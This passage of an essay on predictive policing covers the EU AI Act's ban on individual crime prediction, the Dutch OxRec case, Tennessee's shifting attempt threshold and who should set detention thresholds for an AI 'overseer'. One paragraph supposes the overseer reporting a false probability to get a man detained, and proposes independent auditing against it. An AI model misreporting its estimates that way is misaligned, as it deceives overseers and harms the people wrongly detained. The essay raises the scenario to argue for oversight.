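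The word "solely" causes most of the difficulty. A developer cannot escape the ban by adding a token piece of other information, because the European Commission requires any added information to be "real, substantial and meaningful". The ban does not cover a system that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

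The ban plainly covers a flag based only on the poisoner's temper, but it is less clear whether it covers one based only on a reading of his intention. The reading might count as profiling, since a machine would be processing his personal data to predict his behaviour, and a decision that exists only in his head is not a fact anyone else can verify. On that interpretation the Act would rule out the bare-intention trigger too, but the guidelines do not cover mind-reading and no court has ruled on the question.

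The ban does not cover forecasts about places, such as a map of likely burglaries, or forecasts of administrative offences. It generally does not cover a company that screens customers only to protect its own business, but it does cover a company acting for the police. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the whole Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, and that the guidelines do not explain where law enforcement ends and national security begins. A government could therefore try to run an overseer through its security service, but the Act would apply if it also used the overseer for ordinary policing.

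Police systems that predict individual offending but don't meet all three conditions generally count as "high-risk", so they will need human oversight and other safeguards. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest, according to The National Law Review.

The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the Commission published its guidelines two days later. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the guidelines are non-binding. Breaking the ban can cost a company up to 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to Evans and Nance in *Prohibited practices under the AI Act*. This penalty is a serious threat to a software firm but means little to a police force.

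No regulator appears to have announced a penalty under Article 5(1)(d) so far. The nearest thing to enforcement came from outside the Act, when the Dutch justice ministry told the country's probation service to correct or stop using OxRec, an algorithm that estimates the risk of reoffending. The service had used it about 44,000 times a year. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that investigators found OxRec relied on outdated data, broke privacy law and misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases. The Commission's guidelines cite OxRec in a footnote to a passage on how such systems can help law enforcement. Human oversight was supposed to catch such errors, so the case is a warning against relying on that oversight.

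### Who may set and move the threshold

Tennessee moved its trigger for attempts to a much earlier stage in less than forty years. In 1959 the state's supreme court freed a pharmacist whom the police had arrested as he was about to perform an illegal abortion. He had laid out his instruments in a hotel room but had not yet used them. In 1989 the legislature wrote the phrase "substantial step" into the law and left the courts to decide what it meant. The supreme court interpreted the phrase in 1996, in the case of the two schoolgirls, and by 2003 a dissenting judge was protesting that hardly any limit remained.

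The trigger for intervention moved steadily earlier, as critics of prevention would predict, but it moved in public. Legislators voted, judges published their reasons and other judges disagreed with them, and anyone who thought the trigger had moved too far could campaign to move it back. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote its own standard for reporting dangerous users to the police, and its leaders decided in private how to apply it.

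The probability *p* and the chance of success *e* in the formula are matters of fact, and an overseer may be the best judge of them. But *C* and *H* express how much a person's freedom matters compared with someone else's life. Greater intelligence does not entitle a machine to settle that for the people concerned, so an elected legislature, rather than the overseer, should set those weights and any limit that applies regardless of them.

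This division is not enough if the overseer supplies the only estimate of *p*. If the legislature permits detention above 50 per cent, the overseer could have the man detained by reporting 55 when its real estimate was 45, in effect lowering the threshold without changing the law. Independent auditors would have to compare its estimates with what people did, at least in cases where it was safe to wait.

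People also need to know where the threshold is. A man can tell whether he has bought poison, but not whether a machine puts his chance of killing at 45 or 55 per cent. Unlike a rule based only on probability, a rule based on stages therefore gives him fair warning of what to avoid. This is a reason to require a definite step before anyone uses force, and to use probability only to rule interventions out. A careful plotter will try to avoid the published steps, but the warning is still worth giving, because without it innocent people could not know how to avoid intervention.

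Pressure to lower the threshold will be greatest just after a murder that the overseer foresaw and did not prevent. A legislature could guard against this pressure by delaying when any lower threshold takes effect and having it expire after a few years unless legislators renew it. A permanent threshold would avoid the pressure, but nobody could correct it, just as nobody could correct the God Machine's permanent lists. A new kind of weapon might require an emergency threshold with a shorter delay. A court could still review each use of that threshold afterwards, with access to both the flags that led nowhere and those that seemed right.
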